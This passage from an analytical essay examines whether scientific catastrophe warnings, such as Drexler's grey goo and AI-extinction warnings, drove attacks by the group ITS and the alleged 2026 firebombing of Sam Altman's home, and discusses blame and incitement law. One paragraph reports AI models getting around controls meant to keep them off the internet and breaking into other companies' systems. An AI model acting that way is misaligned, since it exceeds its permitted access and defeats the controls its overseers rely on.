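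Drexler's grey goo scenario may help explain why ITS began with nanotechnology. Phillips suggests that anarcho-primitivist groups saw nanotechnology, a common subject of doomsday science fiction, as the clearest symbol of the power of science run amok. If so, Drexler's scenario had given the field a frightening reputation, which could have attracted militants who had never read his book. Most of this influence would have come through years of retelling by novelists, campaigners and newspapers.

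ITS's own explanation, that nanotechnology was growing quickly, is also plausible. In May 2011 the group complained at length about new degree courses, rising enrolment and agreements with companies such as General Electric and Ford, and Mexican universities were in fact expanding the field. Either explanation would account for a bomb at a nanotechnology department, so the choice of target doesn't show which is right.

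### Whether the violence stopped

ITS wrote in 2014 that its change of ideas had been evident since its sixth communiqué, in January 2012. It claimed five more parcels after that date, including one to a nanotechnology researcher. By its own chronology, then, ITS kept attacking nanotechnologists after it had stopped believing in grey goo.

ITS had a reason to date the change early, but a later date would not alter the result. The claims also continued after March 2014. Sean Fleming, a political scientist who studies Kaczynski and his followers, writes in a passage quoted by UnHerd that ITS and its offshoots went on to claim attacks in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Greece.

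A serious weakness of this test is that people often continue something for different reasons than they started it. By 2012 ITS had a reputation to keep up and critics to answer, and it knew how to make bombs. Its persistence is good evidence that it didn't need the warning to continue, but much weaker evidence of what moved it in April 2011.

### Whether other arguments would have served

The passage on Drexler and Joy makes up about an eighth of the August 2011 communiqué. ITS also claims there that scientists work to satisfy their own psychological needs, that armies pay for nanotechnology, that nanoparticles are dangerous and that technology always extends its domination. A reader who accepted these claims as grounds for a bombing would not have needed the warning about grey goo as well.

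Before August 2011, ITS justified two bombs without citing Drexler or Joy, and it continued to justify attacks after it had disowned grey goo. In the 2014 communiqué where it dismissed Drexler as hungry for attention, it also quoted a remark, which it attributed to Einstein, comparing technological progress to an axe in a madman's hands. This switch from one famous scientist to another suggests that ITS cared more about having a scientist's authority than about the particular danger.

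By then the group also gave less weight to expertise. It refused to discuss the pros and cons of nanotechnology with experts, and said that nobody needed high academic qualifications to see that science was a danger. In 2011 it had relied on Drexler's standing as an engineer to argue the same point.

ITS could have replaced grey goo with another argument, but grey goo may still have brought the group readers and press coverage that its other arguments would not have, because it is more memorable than a complaint about surrogate activities.

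Killers also quote people whose causes they reject. According to ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism*, the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 copied Kaczynski's criticisms of leftists into his manifesto, and the Norwegian far-right terrorist Anders Breivik had plagiarized Kaczynski in 2011. Kaczynski opposed racial supremacy and wrote an essay in 2020 condemning ecofascism. Judging these men's motives by the text they borrowed would wrongly suggest that they were fighting industrial technology.

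### Whether comparable attackers managed without a warning

Kaczynski sent his first bomb eight years before Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. The three people Swiss police stopped near Zurich in 2010 and the two who shot Adinolfi in Genoa in 2012 also seem not to have relied on a scientist's warning of catastrophe.

More recent attackers have had a wide range of grievances. In *A Silent Escalation*, Mauro Lubrano (2026), who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, describes several attacks from that year. A group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity. Near Bourges, in France, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities and cut power to arms factories. In Indianapolis, somebody fired shots into a city councillor's home and, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological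 change*, left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Nothing in these accounts suggests that a scientist's warning of catastrophe played a part.

The comparison also has to include people who heard such warnings and stayed peaceful. ETC Group publicized grey goo for years and condemned the bombings. Barbara Harthorn, who directed a centre on nanotechnology and society at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Phillips that most of the 125 green groups she had tracked around the world restricted themselves to questions of health and environmental safety. Even wanting to abolish modern technology doesn't inevitably lead to violence. The Lowy Institute describes a group called Anti-Tech Revolution that wants to dismantle the technological system by legal and non-violent means.

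So a catastrophe warning is neither necessary nor sufficient for an anti-technology attack, but it could still be a cause. Smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer, even though most smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. To find out whether warnings raise the risk of violence, researchers would have to compare people who had taken them seriously with similar people who had not. Nobody seems to have made that comparison for warnings about grey goo.

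### What Kaczynski's private papers add

Researchers have only ITS's public texts. Kaczynski also left journals, drafts and decades of letters, so researchers can check what he told the public against what he wrote for himself. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, used Kaczynski's prison correspondence and the papers the FBI took from his cabin to test whether environmentalism had motivated him.

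At the time of Kaczynski's trial, the defence attributed the bombings to mental illness, while prosecutors said his ideology was a cover for hatred and revenge. Prosecutors could point to a journal entry from April 1971 in which he wrote that his motive was "simply personal revenge", but in the same entry he said he wanted revenge on the "whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" for what it was doing to freedom. Fleming concludes that his motives were both personal and political. In his view, Kaczynski's psychology may help explain why he became violent, but only his ideology explains why he attacked scientists and executives rather than, for example, people he held private grudges against.

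Fleming also used dates to distinguish influences from later additions. Some critics thought Kaczynski had added "wild nature" to his 1995 manifesto merely to attract supporters, but Fleming found the idea in a letter from 1969, nine years before the first bomb, so it could have moved him. Radical environmentalism could not have moved him at the start, because he first heard of Earth First!, the best-known radical environmentalist group of the time, in about 1987, almost ten years into his campaign. Fleming concludes that he read this literature because it expressed views he already held. ITS's use of Drexler and Joy looks similar, though there are no private papers to confirm it.

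Kaczynski apparently used a radical environmentalist publication, *Live Wild or Die*, to select some of his targets. Writers who had no part in making him hostile may still have helped determine whom he attacked. This is a good reason to consider a text's influence on the choice of target separately from its influence on motive, and not to assume that a text was harmless because its reader was already dangerous.

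Kaczynski's papers also show that public statements can mislead. He called himself an anarchist in his communiqués because he wanted a recognizable label, though he knew little about anarchism, and he later called this a "big, big mistake". Another scholar had noticed similarities between the manifesto and conservative German critics of technology, but Fleming found no evidence that Kaczynski had read them, so similar wording is weak evidence of influence. ITS named its sources, so it had certainly come across them by August 2011, but we can't tell from a footnote when it first read them or what difference they made.

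### How far ideology explains the violence

Large studies of attacks cover many more people, but in much less detail. Fleming cites a 2017 study by Michael Loadenthal of 11,562 illegal incidents associated with the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010. Only four, about one in 2,900, were fatal. Kaczynski carried out three, and Fleming argues that he was not an environmentalist. The fourth was the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn by an animal rights activist, who said he had acted to protect Muslims.

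This is fairly strong evidence that catastrophe warnings alone don't make people kill. Environmental activists heard decades of scientific warnings about extinction, pollution and climate change, and some broke the law thousands of times, but they almost never killed anyone. However, the study did not measure who believed which warning, and its result depends on how researchers classify a handful of killers.

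Fleming attributes the restraint to the activists' beliefs about life. Radical environmentalists tended to regard all living things as sacred and nature as cooperative, which made killing hard to justify. Kaczynski saw nature as a violent struggle in which killing was normal, and ITS similarly wrote that the human species is "conflictual by nature". On this account, beliefs about whether killing is permissible matter most, and militants did not get these from Drexler or Joy.

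Even a belief that killing is permissible may not be enough to lead a group to kill. Deep Green Resistance and a few other radical groups have defended killing as necessary to avert ecological collapse, but Fleming finds that none of them seems to have acted on this.

Lubrano gives expectations of catastrophe a larger role. *Stop the Machines* (2025), a summary of his book of the same name, distinguishes three kinds of threat that people see in technology: to their livelihoods, to their sense of who they are and how they relate to others, and to humanity's existence. Lubrano associates the most violent strain of opposition with the third. He also finds an apocalyptic outlook among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists such as ITS, and eco-fascists, and argues that it creates urgency and helps to legitimize violence. His earlier journal article, also called *Stop the Machines* (2021),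 reached a similar conclusion.

But the apocalypses he describes owe little to scientists. The anarchists fear a "prison-society" run by a technological elite, the eco-extremists think industrial civilization will destroy itself, and the eco-fascists expect a race war. A scientist's warning might strengthen such expectations, but these militants had other sources for them. It is also hard to tell whether a belief common to violent groups causes their violence without knowing how many peaceful people share it.

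Other experts have suggested that optimism about technology can do as much damage as fear. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reported the view that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. This is an opinion, not a finding, but it fits ITS's first communiqué quite well. There the group listed scientists' promises about nanotechnology, including clean water, cures for diseases and more nutritious food, and compared them with those made at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

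### How much a few cases can show

Lubrano points out that nobody has compiled a comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks, and that researchers have often misclassified those they do count. Any general claim about what motivates these attackers therefore rests on a few well-known cases.

No scientist's catastrophe warning seems to have started the violence in the cases of Kaczynski, the Zurich group and the Genoa pair. If such warnings help to start a share *p* of all anti-technology campaigns, the chance that three campaigns picked at random would all lack this influence is (1 − *p*)³. This falls below the usual 5% threshold only if *p* is more than about 63%, so the three cases are compatible with warnings helping to start more than half of all campaigns. Researchers would need 29 such cases in a row to rule out a share of 10% or more at the same threshold.

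Even this calculation gives the cases too much weight, because they are neither a random sample nor independent of one another. ITS modeled itself on Kaczynski, declared its affinity with the Zurich prisoners and quoted the Genoa attackers.

Even as a single case, ITS provides good evidence that Drexler's warning did not start the group's hostility to technology, because it had bombed a university before it first cited him. The evidence is also good that ITS used the warning as a replaceable argument. It remains unclear whether grey goo's reputation helped draw the group towards nanotechnology, and a dated notebook or reading list from a member would be more useful on that question than another communiqué. The man accused of the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home had reportedly discussed violence against chief executives in a podcast interview months earlier.

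## The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and warnings of AI extinction

San Francisco police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb, at OpenAI's headquarters on the morning of 10 April 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of trying to kill Sam Altman less than two hours earlier. He was allegedly carrying a document about "our impending extinction", and in January he had told an interviewer that he feared AI would kill everyone.

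ITS was hostile to technology long before it quoted Drexler, whereas Moreno-Gama, by his own account, was delighted with AI until he heard the warnings. His case is much harder to reconcile with the view that catastrophe warnings only ever give militants excuses.

### The allegations and the court case

The fullest official account is *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the FBI affidavit behind the federal charges. It alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. Moreno-Gama threw a lit incendiary device at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. The top of a driveway gate caught fire, but nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found more incendiary devices and a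 three-part document.

The first part is titled "Your Last Warning" and bears Moreno-Gama's name. Its author says he "killed/attempted to kill" Altman, and lists names and addresses of people who run or fund AI companies. He writes that if he is going to call on others to kill, he "must lead by example". The second part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discusses AI's danger to humanity. The third is a letter to Altman in case he survived, urging him to take his survival as a divine sign and redeem himself. Villalobos writes that Moreno-Gama apparently wrote all three parts and emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says he also asked others to join his movement.

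Villalobos quotes only a few lines of the document and does not mention it citing any researcher, book or organization. She says she included only the facts needed to justify an arrest, so the full text may cite some.

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison. They also charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that covers incendiary devices. US Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

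He also faces eight state charges, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *If I am going to advocate for others to kill* that these include two counts of attempted murder, one each for Altman and a security guard. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

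At a bail hearing that month, the prosecutor said the defendant had planned the attack for weeks. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he was a community-college student who worked at a pizzeria, had no criminal record, and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail as a danger to the public.

Police also considered whether he had help. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, though the call is slim evidence of a conspiracy.

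On 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August. Rodríguez (2026), in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, reported from court that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though the defence was not pursuing this for now. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack.

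### What Moreno-Gama had watched, joined and written

The best evidence of what influenced him is an interview he gave three months before the attack. Podcast host Andy Mills recorded it in January 2026 and released it in April as an episode of The Last Invention, *Sam Altman’s Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026). Mills's team had found him on the Discord server of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking). According to Longview Investigations, the podcast's newsletter, he posted there as "Butlerian Jihad", a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

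Moreno-Gama told Mills that he was in his second year of high school when ChatGPT came out and thought it was "the greatest thing on earth" because it could do his homework. He wondered what it was and started watching videos about AI. The first was "probably" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he also mentioned the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Connor Leahy. He hoped Yudkowsky was wrong, but after following the debates he decided that hardly anyone had properly answered Yudkowsky's main arguments. He talked about the subject so much at home that his mother suggested he join an organization. He said he joined PauseAI in 2024.

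When Mills asked whether he mainly feared economic disruption, an AI dictatorship or extinction, he chose extinction. He did not object to chatbots or AI for scientific research. He wanted laws to regulate AI, perhaps with a cap on new data centres. He compared the situation to a bridge whose engineer gives it a 25% chance of collapsing.

His answers about violence were more evasive. He said people had to exhaust peaceful means first. Asked whether "whatever means necessary" would be justified if the industry carried on, he replied "no comment". He played down as mere provocation a post about "Luigi-ing" chief executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering a health-insurance executive in 2024. He agreed that killing Altman would not be wise, but his reasons were that one person could not make much difference and that it was "not practical". He did not say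 it would be wrong, and someone who rejects murder only because it won't work may change his mind if he comes to think it might.

PauseAI and Moreno-Gama mean different things by "joined". PauseAI says he joined only its public Discord server, where he posted 34 messages in about two years, and that he took part in no events or campaigns. Moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, published on technology investor Garry Tan's site Garry's List, counters that he "held six community roles within PauseAI". But a Discord role can be just a label on a user's account, so this does not show that he did any work for the group.

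PauseAI has an obvious interest in playing down the connection, but it volunteered that one of its moderators began deleting the suspect's messages after the attack. The moderator stopped when the group realized that investigators might need them.

In a message on 3 December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act" (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). According to Stop AI, whose account Goldman also quotes, he introduced himself on its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he got a firm "yes".

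Journalists have also found writings under his name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) dates six Substack posts to January through March 2026, including one called "A Eulogy for Man". *A 20-year-old wrote ‘we are close to midnight’*, a summary of local reporting on the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy, adds that his posts cited warnings by both Elon Musk and Yudkowsky. That claim is second-hand, and all these writings are weaker evidence than the interview because they are attributed to him by account name.

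Moreno-Gama named Yudkowsky as an influence and took part in the two groups' forums, but nobody has produced a message in which Yudkowsky or either group encouraged him to attack anyone. People can still only guess why he traveled to California in April.

### Who warns of extinction from AI

ITS relied on a warning that Drexler had revised seven years earlier. Moreno-Gama could not have found a similar revision of the AI warnings, because prominent people in the field were still making them.

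Altman himself was among those who warned that AI could cause human extinction. In a 2015 blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reported that he was still warning of extinction eight years later, when he ran OpenAI. The latest warnings in the table come from the *Scientific American* article *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026).

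| Date | Who | Warning | Connection with AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others | AI could have catastrophic effects on society, so companies should pause the next generation of systems for six months | Musk co-founded OpenAI and started a rival that year |
| May 2023 | Altman and others | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Altman runs OpenAI |
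| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | If anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die | None; both work at a research institute |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic and OpenAI are "gambling with our lives" | He had worked for both and had just resigned from Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | The chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is above 10% | He leads research on AI alignment at Anthropic |

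Coxon's and Hubinger's statements came five months after the attack and cannot have influenced it, but they show that the warnings have not faded as the technology has advanced.

Some of these are better examples of admissions against interest than anything ITS found. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger publicly agreed with him while still working for the company he was criticizing. Altman's warnings are more ambiguous, since a chief executive who calls his technology a threat to the species is also telling investors how powerful it is. Moreno-Gama's comparison with the bridge depends on this sort of admission, because it is the engineer who estimates the chance of collapse. Moreno-Gama did not say where he got the 25% figure, which is much lower than Yudkowsky would give.

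People can also partly check AI warnings against existing systems, which nobody could do with replicators. Hall describes a security test in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic disclosed several break-ins by its own models. Coxon and Hubinger see such incidents as early signs of a possible catastrophe. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, thinks they have mostly been ordinary security failures, though he won't predict the future. The incidents are evidence about existing systems, but they don't establish that AI will kill everyone.

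ITS had to leave out Drexler's bottle of chemicals to make grey goo look unstoppable. Someone who wants to frighten readers about AI can quote Yudkowsky accurately and in full on the danger, and only has to leave out his proposed remedy of laws and treaties.

### Whether the warnings moved him

If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama wanted humanity to survive, whereas ITS put wild nature above people. A treaty that stopped companies from building artificial general intelligence would have given him what he asked for in January, but ITS would have dismissed it as an attempt to fix the system it hated.

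The five tests that count against grey goo as a cause of ITS's campaign give a different result here. ITS bombed a university before it cited a scientist, but Moreno-Gama said that videos he watched turned his enthusiasm for AI into alarm. He said this before he faced criminal charges, so he was not shaping a legal defence. However, he was recalling events from about three years earlier and was not certain which video came first. Online videos had also changed his politics before. By his account, he first watched clips of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and later supported the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. A teenager so easily swayed might have found another cause if he had never heard of Yudkowsky.

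The alleged targets also fit the warning. Someone afraid of superhuman AI would target the people trying to build it, and the document reportedly lists AI executives, board members and investors. Nothing on the list resembles the farming institute, the Greenpeace office or the gut-virus researcher that ITS claimed as targets. But Altman is probably the most famous person in the industry, so a man who had lost his job to a chatbot might have picked him too.

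Moreno-Gama would also have found it harder than ITS did to replace the warning with another argument. His other complaint in the interview was that AI companies had never asked for the public's consent. When Mills pointed out that nobody had voted on the light bulb either, Moreno-Gama answered that it did not carry a one in four chance of killing everyone. His argument about consent therefore depended on the danger. The full document might change this conclusion if it contains other grievances.

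Two of the tests are less informative. Police arrested Moreno-Gama the same morning, so it is unknown whether he would have continued if he had stopped believing in the danger. Other attackers have acted without a scientist's warning, and his "Luigi" post suggests that he knew of an example of attacking executives that had nothing to do with AI.

The warnings alone can't explain the timing of the attack. The defendant had known Yudkowsky's arguments since at least 2024, and in January 2026 he was still telling Mills that killing Altman would be unwise. Either he was hiding his intentions or something changed in the next three months, which the defence attributes to psychosis. The prosecutor's evidence of weeks of planning doesn't rule out psychosis, because people can plan carefully while acting on a delusion.

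Mental illness and the warnings can both be part of the explanation. People with psychosis often build delusions from ideas they have already encountered, and Fleming's distinction between what made Kaczynski violent and what led him to his targets could apply here too. Moreno-Gama probably got his fear of AI from the warnings and, if he is guilty, his target too, but it is much less clear that they turned him towards violence. The warnings still contributed more to this case than Drexler's and Joy's did to ITS's attacks.

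### The dispute over blame

Within days, people on every side of the AI debate blamed each other's language for the attack. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Garry's List called such attacks the "predictable endpoint of a specific ideology".

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter against what she calls AI panic, made the argument more carefully. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious followers looking for a purpose "even without explicit calls for violence". This fits what Moreno-Gama said about himself. She added that no one should be surprised when someone goes to extremes if people like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent. She may be right when the audience is very large, because almost any frightening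 idea will then eventually reach someone dangerous, but that doesn't show how much the warnings raise the risk.

Altman suggested a different cause, a long and partly critical investigation of him that *The New Yorker* had published days before the attack. According to NonZero Newsletter, he called the article "incendiary" in a blog post and wondered whether the attack showed "the power of words and narratives". If the prosecutor is right that Moreno-Gama had been planning for weeks, the article cannot have given him the idea.

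In the same post, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were "justified", but he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer replied that Altman and other heads of AI companies had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms, and that his post used some of the same language. This is a fair point against anyone who blames "doomers" and exempts Altman. It explains the attack less well, because Moreno-Gama credited Yudkowsky with persuading him. Altman's warnings may have made Yudkowsky's more believable, but Moreno-Gama did not say so in the interview.

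Others, such as the experts in Combs's report, blamed the industry's own talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive. Moreno-Gama's interview gives this view some support. He complained that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, would never let people vote on it "because we know who would win". But he also said that governments had regulated technology before and could do it again, so in January he did not seem to think AI was unstoppable.

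Mauro Lubrano, the specialist in anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it is easy to conflate groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology. He thought it would be wrong to blame the violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause. He also warned that ignoring their concerns could breed resentment and push a few people further, and cited the Luddites as a precedent.

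AI safety organizations condemned the attack immediately. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was behind the March 2023 letter and is PauseAI's largest single funder. Its head, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Yudkowsky argued that violence would not reduce the risk. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which is separate from the global group, said critics had smeared her by linking her to the attack. She also said PauseAI US had no reason to think the suspect had much to do with the group. Reporters began asking her about the suspect while she was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress.

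PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* also pointed out that AI developers themselves keep voicing concern about extinction. Another PauseAI article, *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, relayed an investigation into Acutus, a news site that had accused safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism" after the attack. The article alleges that at least one of the site's journalists does not exist. It also alleges a link to OpenAI, but it says only that the campaign "appears to lead" there, and PauseAI is a party to the dispute.

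Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that there had been warning signs all along. She cited the November 2025 lockdown, when OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and he was still missing the following April. Stop AI alerted the AI companies' security teams, though it said in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* that it knew of no specific threat. Stop AI's aim is to stop superhuman AI, so fear of extinction may well have played a part, but none of these accounts includes his own reasons.

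PauseAI's main defence was that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly said that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, and organizing may well have restrained people who never made the news, but it did not restrain Moreno-Gama. He had found both groups months or years before the attack, and both had told him, in effect, that talk of violence was unwelcome. Stop AI says he then fell silent in the group, so no one there could have urged restraint on him after that.

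## Whether researchers answer for what militants make of their warnings

NonZero Newsletter reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI said of the "doomers" that when people put such ideas out there, "they do have consequences". Ideas can have consequences without anyone being to blame. People who argue about responsibility for an attack tend to treat four different claims about the person who gave the warning as one.

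A researcher *contributes causally* to an attack if, without their warning, the attack would not have happened or would have had a different victim. A researcher *foresees* misuse if they realize somebody may use the warning to justify violence, and *intends* it if they publish the warning to bring about violence. A researcher is *blameworthy* if publishing the warning in that way was wrong and they have no good excuse.

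Whether people are to blame for what they say doesn't depend only on whether it helps to cause violence. If a doctor truthfully tells a patient that a factory's waste gave him cancer, and the patient then stabs the factory's manager, her words helped to cause the stabbing. If she has given such news often enough, she may even have foreseen that some patient would do something terrible. But she did nothing wrong, because the patient was entitled to know. A man who posts a plea for someone to murder the manager is blameworthy even if nobody reads it.

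An attacker's free choice doesn't clear everyone else of blame. If it did, it would also clear the man who posted the plea. One person can also bear less blame without anyone else bearing more. If the defence is right that Moreno-Gama was psychotic in April 2026, he may be less to blame for anything he did, but that doesn't make Eliezer Yudkowsky more to blame.

### Four kinds of speaker

All four speakers in this table might help cause an attack, but they differ in what they foresee and intend, and in how they treat their audience.

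| Speaker | Foresees misuse? | Intends violence? | Blameworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a risk with its conditions | Only in general terms | No | No |
| Exaggerates the risk | Only in general terms | No | Yes, for misleading people, and more so if this leads to an attack |
| Names individuals as culprits | More specifically | Usually not | Depends on whom they name and what they say |
| Calls for attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, even if nobody acts |

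Stating the conditions on a warning protects a researcher from blame, but it does little to prevent attacks because militants can omit those conditions, as ITS did with Drexler's warning.

People exaggerate a danger when they present it as greater than they believe it is, or than they have grounds to believe. After the attack on Altman's home, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan drew attention to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is extreme, but it states what they believe, so a charge of exaggeration has to be that their evidence doesn't support so much confidence. That is a serious criticism, but of their judgement rather than their honesty. ETC Group came closer to deliberate exaggeration when it publicized grey goo, which did not particularly worry its own director.

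Critics often need to name people. Sustained criticism of OpenAI's decisions has to mention Altman, who is powerful enough to answer back. But describing named people as murderers of the whole human race is dangerous because it gives a violent reader a target and a reason. Kaczynski apparently found some of his targets in a radical publication. Listing junior researchers or printing home addresses makes an attack easier and adds nothing to public debate.

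ITS clearly called for attacks in a note it left with its second bomb, in May 2011, demanding "fire" for nanotechnology and the people who sustain it. The document that police allegedly found on Moreno-Gama also urged others to kill.

### Where the law draws the line

Incitement is speech that urges others to commit a crime, and American law defines it very narrowly. In the 1960s a Ku Klux Klan leader told a filmed rally in Ohio that "there might have to be some revengeance taken" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), ruling that a state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is aimed at producing "imminent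 lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

This test protects careful speakers and exaggerators, and often people who call for attacks. In the United States, an essay arguing that people should someday burn down AI laboratories is probably lawful, but urging an angry crowd outside a laboratory to burn it down now probably isn't.

Naming individuals can break other laws. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled six to five that posters and a website naming abortion doctors were unlawful threats, partly because murders had followed similar earlier posters.

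British law reaches further. Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to publish a statement that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as directly or indirectly encouraging terrorism. According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Explanation of offence* (2026), the publisher must either intend to encourage terrorism or be reckless about it, which roughly means seeing the risk and unreasonably taking it. The attack doesn't have to be imminent, and the statement doesn't have to actually encourage anyone. Praise for a past attack can count if the audience would take the attack as an example to follow. The Reviewer illustrates this with someone who posts a picture of the man who murdered Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand, and calls him a hero.

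Britain can punish a person who foresaw violence without intending it, which the United States generally cannot do under *Brandenburg*. An ordinary catastrophe warning is still lawful, because a court must first consider what the whole statement encourages. A reasonable person who reads that AI may kill everyone and that governments should ban it would see encouragement to pass a law. The reasonable-person test dates from 2019. The original Act referred to how some or all of the actual audience would understand the statement, so it gave more weight to a militant's unusual reading.

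Human Rights Watch objects that the offence is too vague for people to know what they may say, covers recklessness, and requires no causal link between the speech and actual encouragement. These are good objections to a crime that carries 15 years. A review of the offence is examining its use online and whether the law needs changing, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Terms of Reference* (2026).

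Neither country requires prosecutors to prove that the speech caused an attack. In a separate opinion in *Brandenburg*, Justice William Douglas quoted an earlier judge, Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "every idea is an incitement" because people act on what they believe. Holmes thought that incitement in the narrower sense differed from opinion only in "the speaker's enthusiasm for the result". Drexler and Yudkowsky had no enthusiasm for attacks on researchers. But the law is a poor guide to blame, because in both countries a person can wildly exaggerate a danger without breaking these laws.

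### The Mexican dispute of 2012

A year after the Monterrey Tec bombing, Mexican scientists and campaigners argued about responsibility in interviews with Phillips. One of them was Beatriz Xoconostle Cázares, a Cinvestav biotechnologist who regularly debated ETC Group in public. Arsonists had burned her laboratory in September 2011.

Xoconostle did not blame ETC Group for the fire, but she thought it was helping to spread fears that extremists could foreseeably misuse, and that it might contribute to violence without intending to. She said the groups opposing her work were small, but "they know how to communicate".

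She was right that extremists would use ETC Group's work, since ITS had already recommended one of the group's reports. But that report can't have started the bombings, because the group published it in May 2011, after the first parcel bomb. The group's older warnings, which had helped spread the grey goo scare, could have reached ITS earlier.

Miguel Méndez Rojas, the nanotechnology coordinator in Puebla, complained that ETC Group "promotes beliefs, but they are not based on facts". He was accusing the group of exaggeration, which would matter just as much if nobody had ever attacked a laboratory. The charge is fair about grey goo, but less fair about the group's complaint that nobody had done enough toxicological studies of engineered nanoparticles, since many researchers shared that worry.

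Silvia Ribeiro of ETC Group denied that the group's reports lacked facts, and said it had no links to ITS and had condemned the violence. This was a good answer to an accusation of complicity, but Xoconostle hadn't made one. Ribeiro did not say whether her group's warnings could be useful to extremists who had no connection with it.

Ribeiro claimed that the bombings helped nanotechnology by polarizing the debate. She reasoned that violent people and uncritical defenders of the field were together preventing an open discussion of the facts. ITS replied in its seventh communiqué, in February 2013, calling her naive and writing that nanotechnology would have kept growing without the attacks. It suggested that she ask researchers who now lived in fear whether they worked better "scared and hidden".

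ITS had a point about growth. Nanotechnology enrolment rose after the bombings, but it might have risen anyway. Ribeiro had a better case about public debate, and ITS did not answer it. Phillips cites a review of 22 surveys from the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan, in which more than half of respondents on average knew "nothing at all" about nanotechnology. If Mexicans were similar, many could have first heard of nanotechnology because of a bomb, as ITS itself had boasted in September 2011. Someone who learns of a technology that way may well associate all its critics with the bombers.

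ETC Group was not to blame for the bombings. It did not want them, and ITS despised it. But ETC Group does deserve criticism for helping to keep the grey goo scare going.

### The argument for restraint

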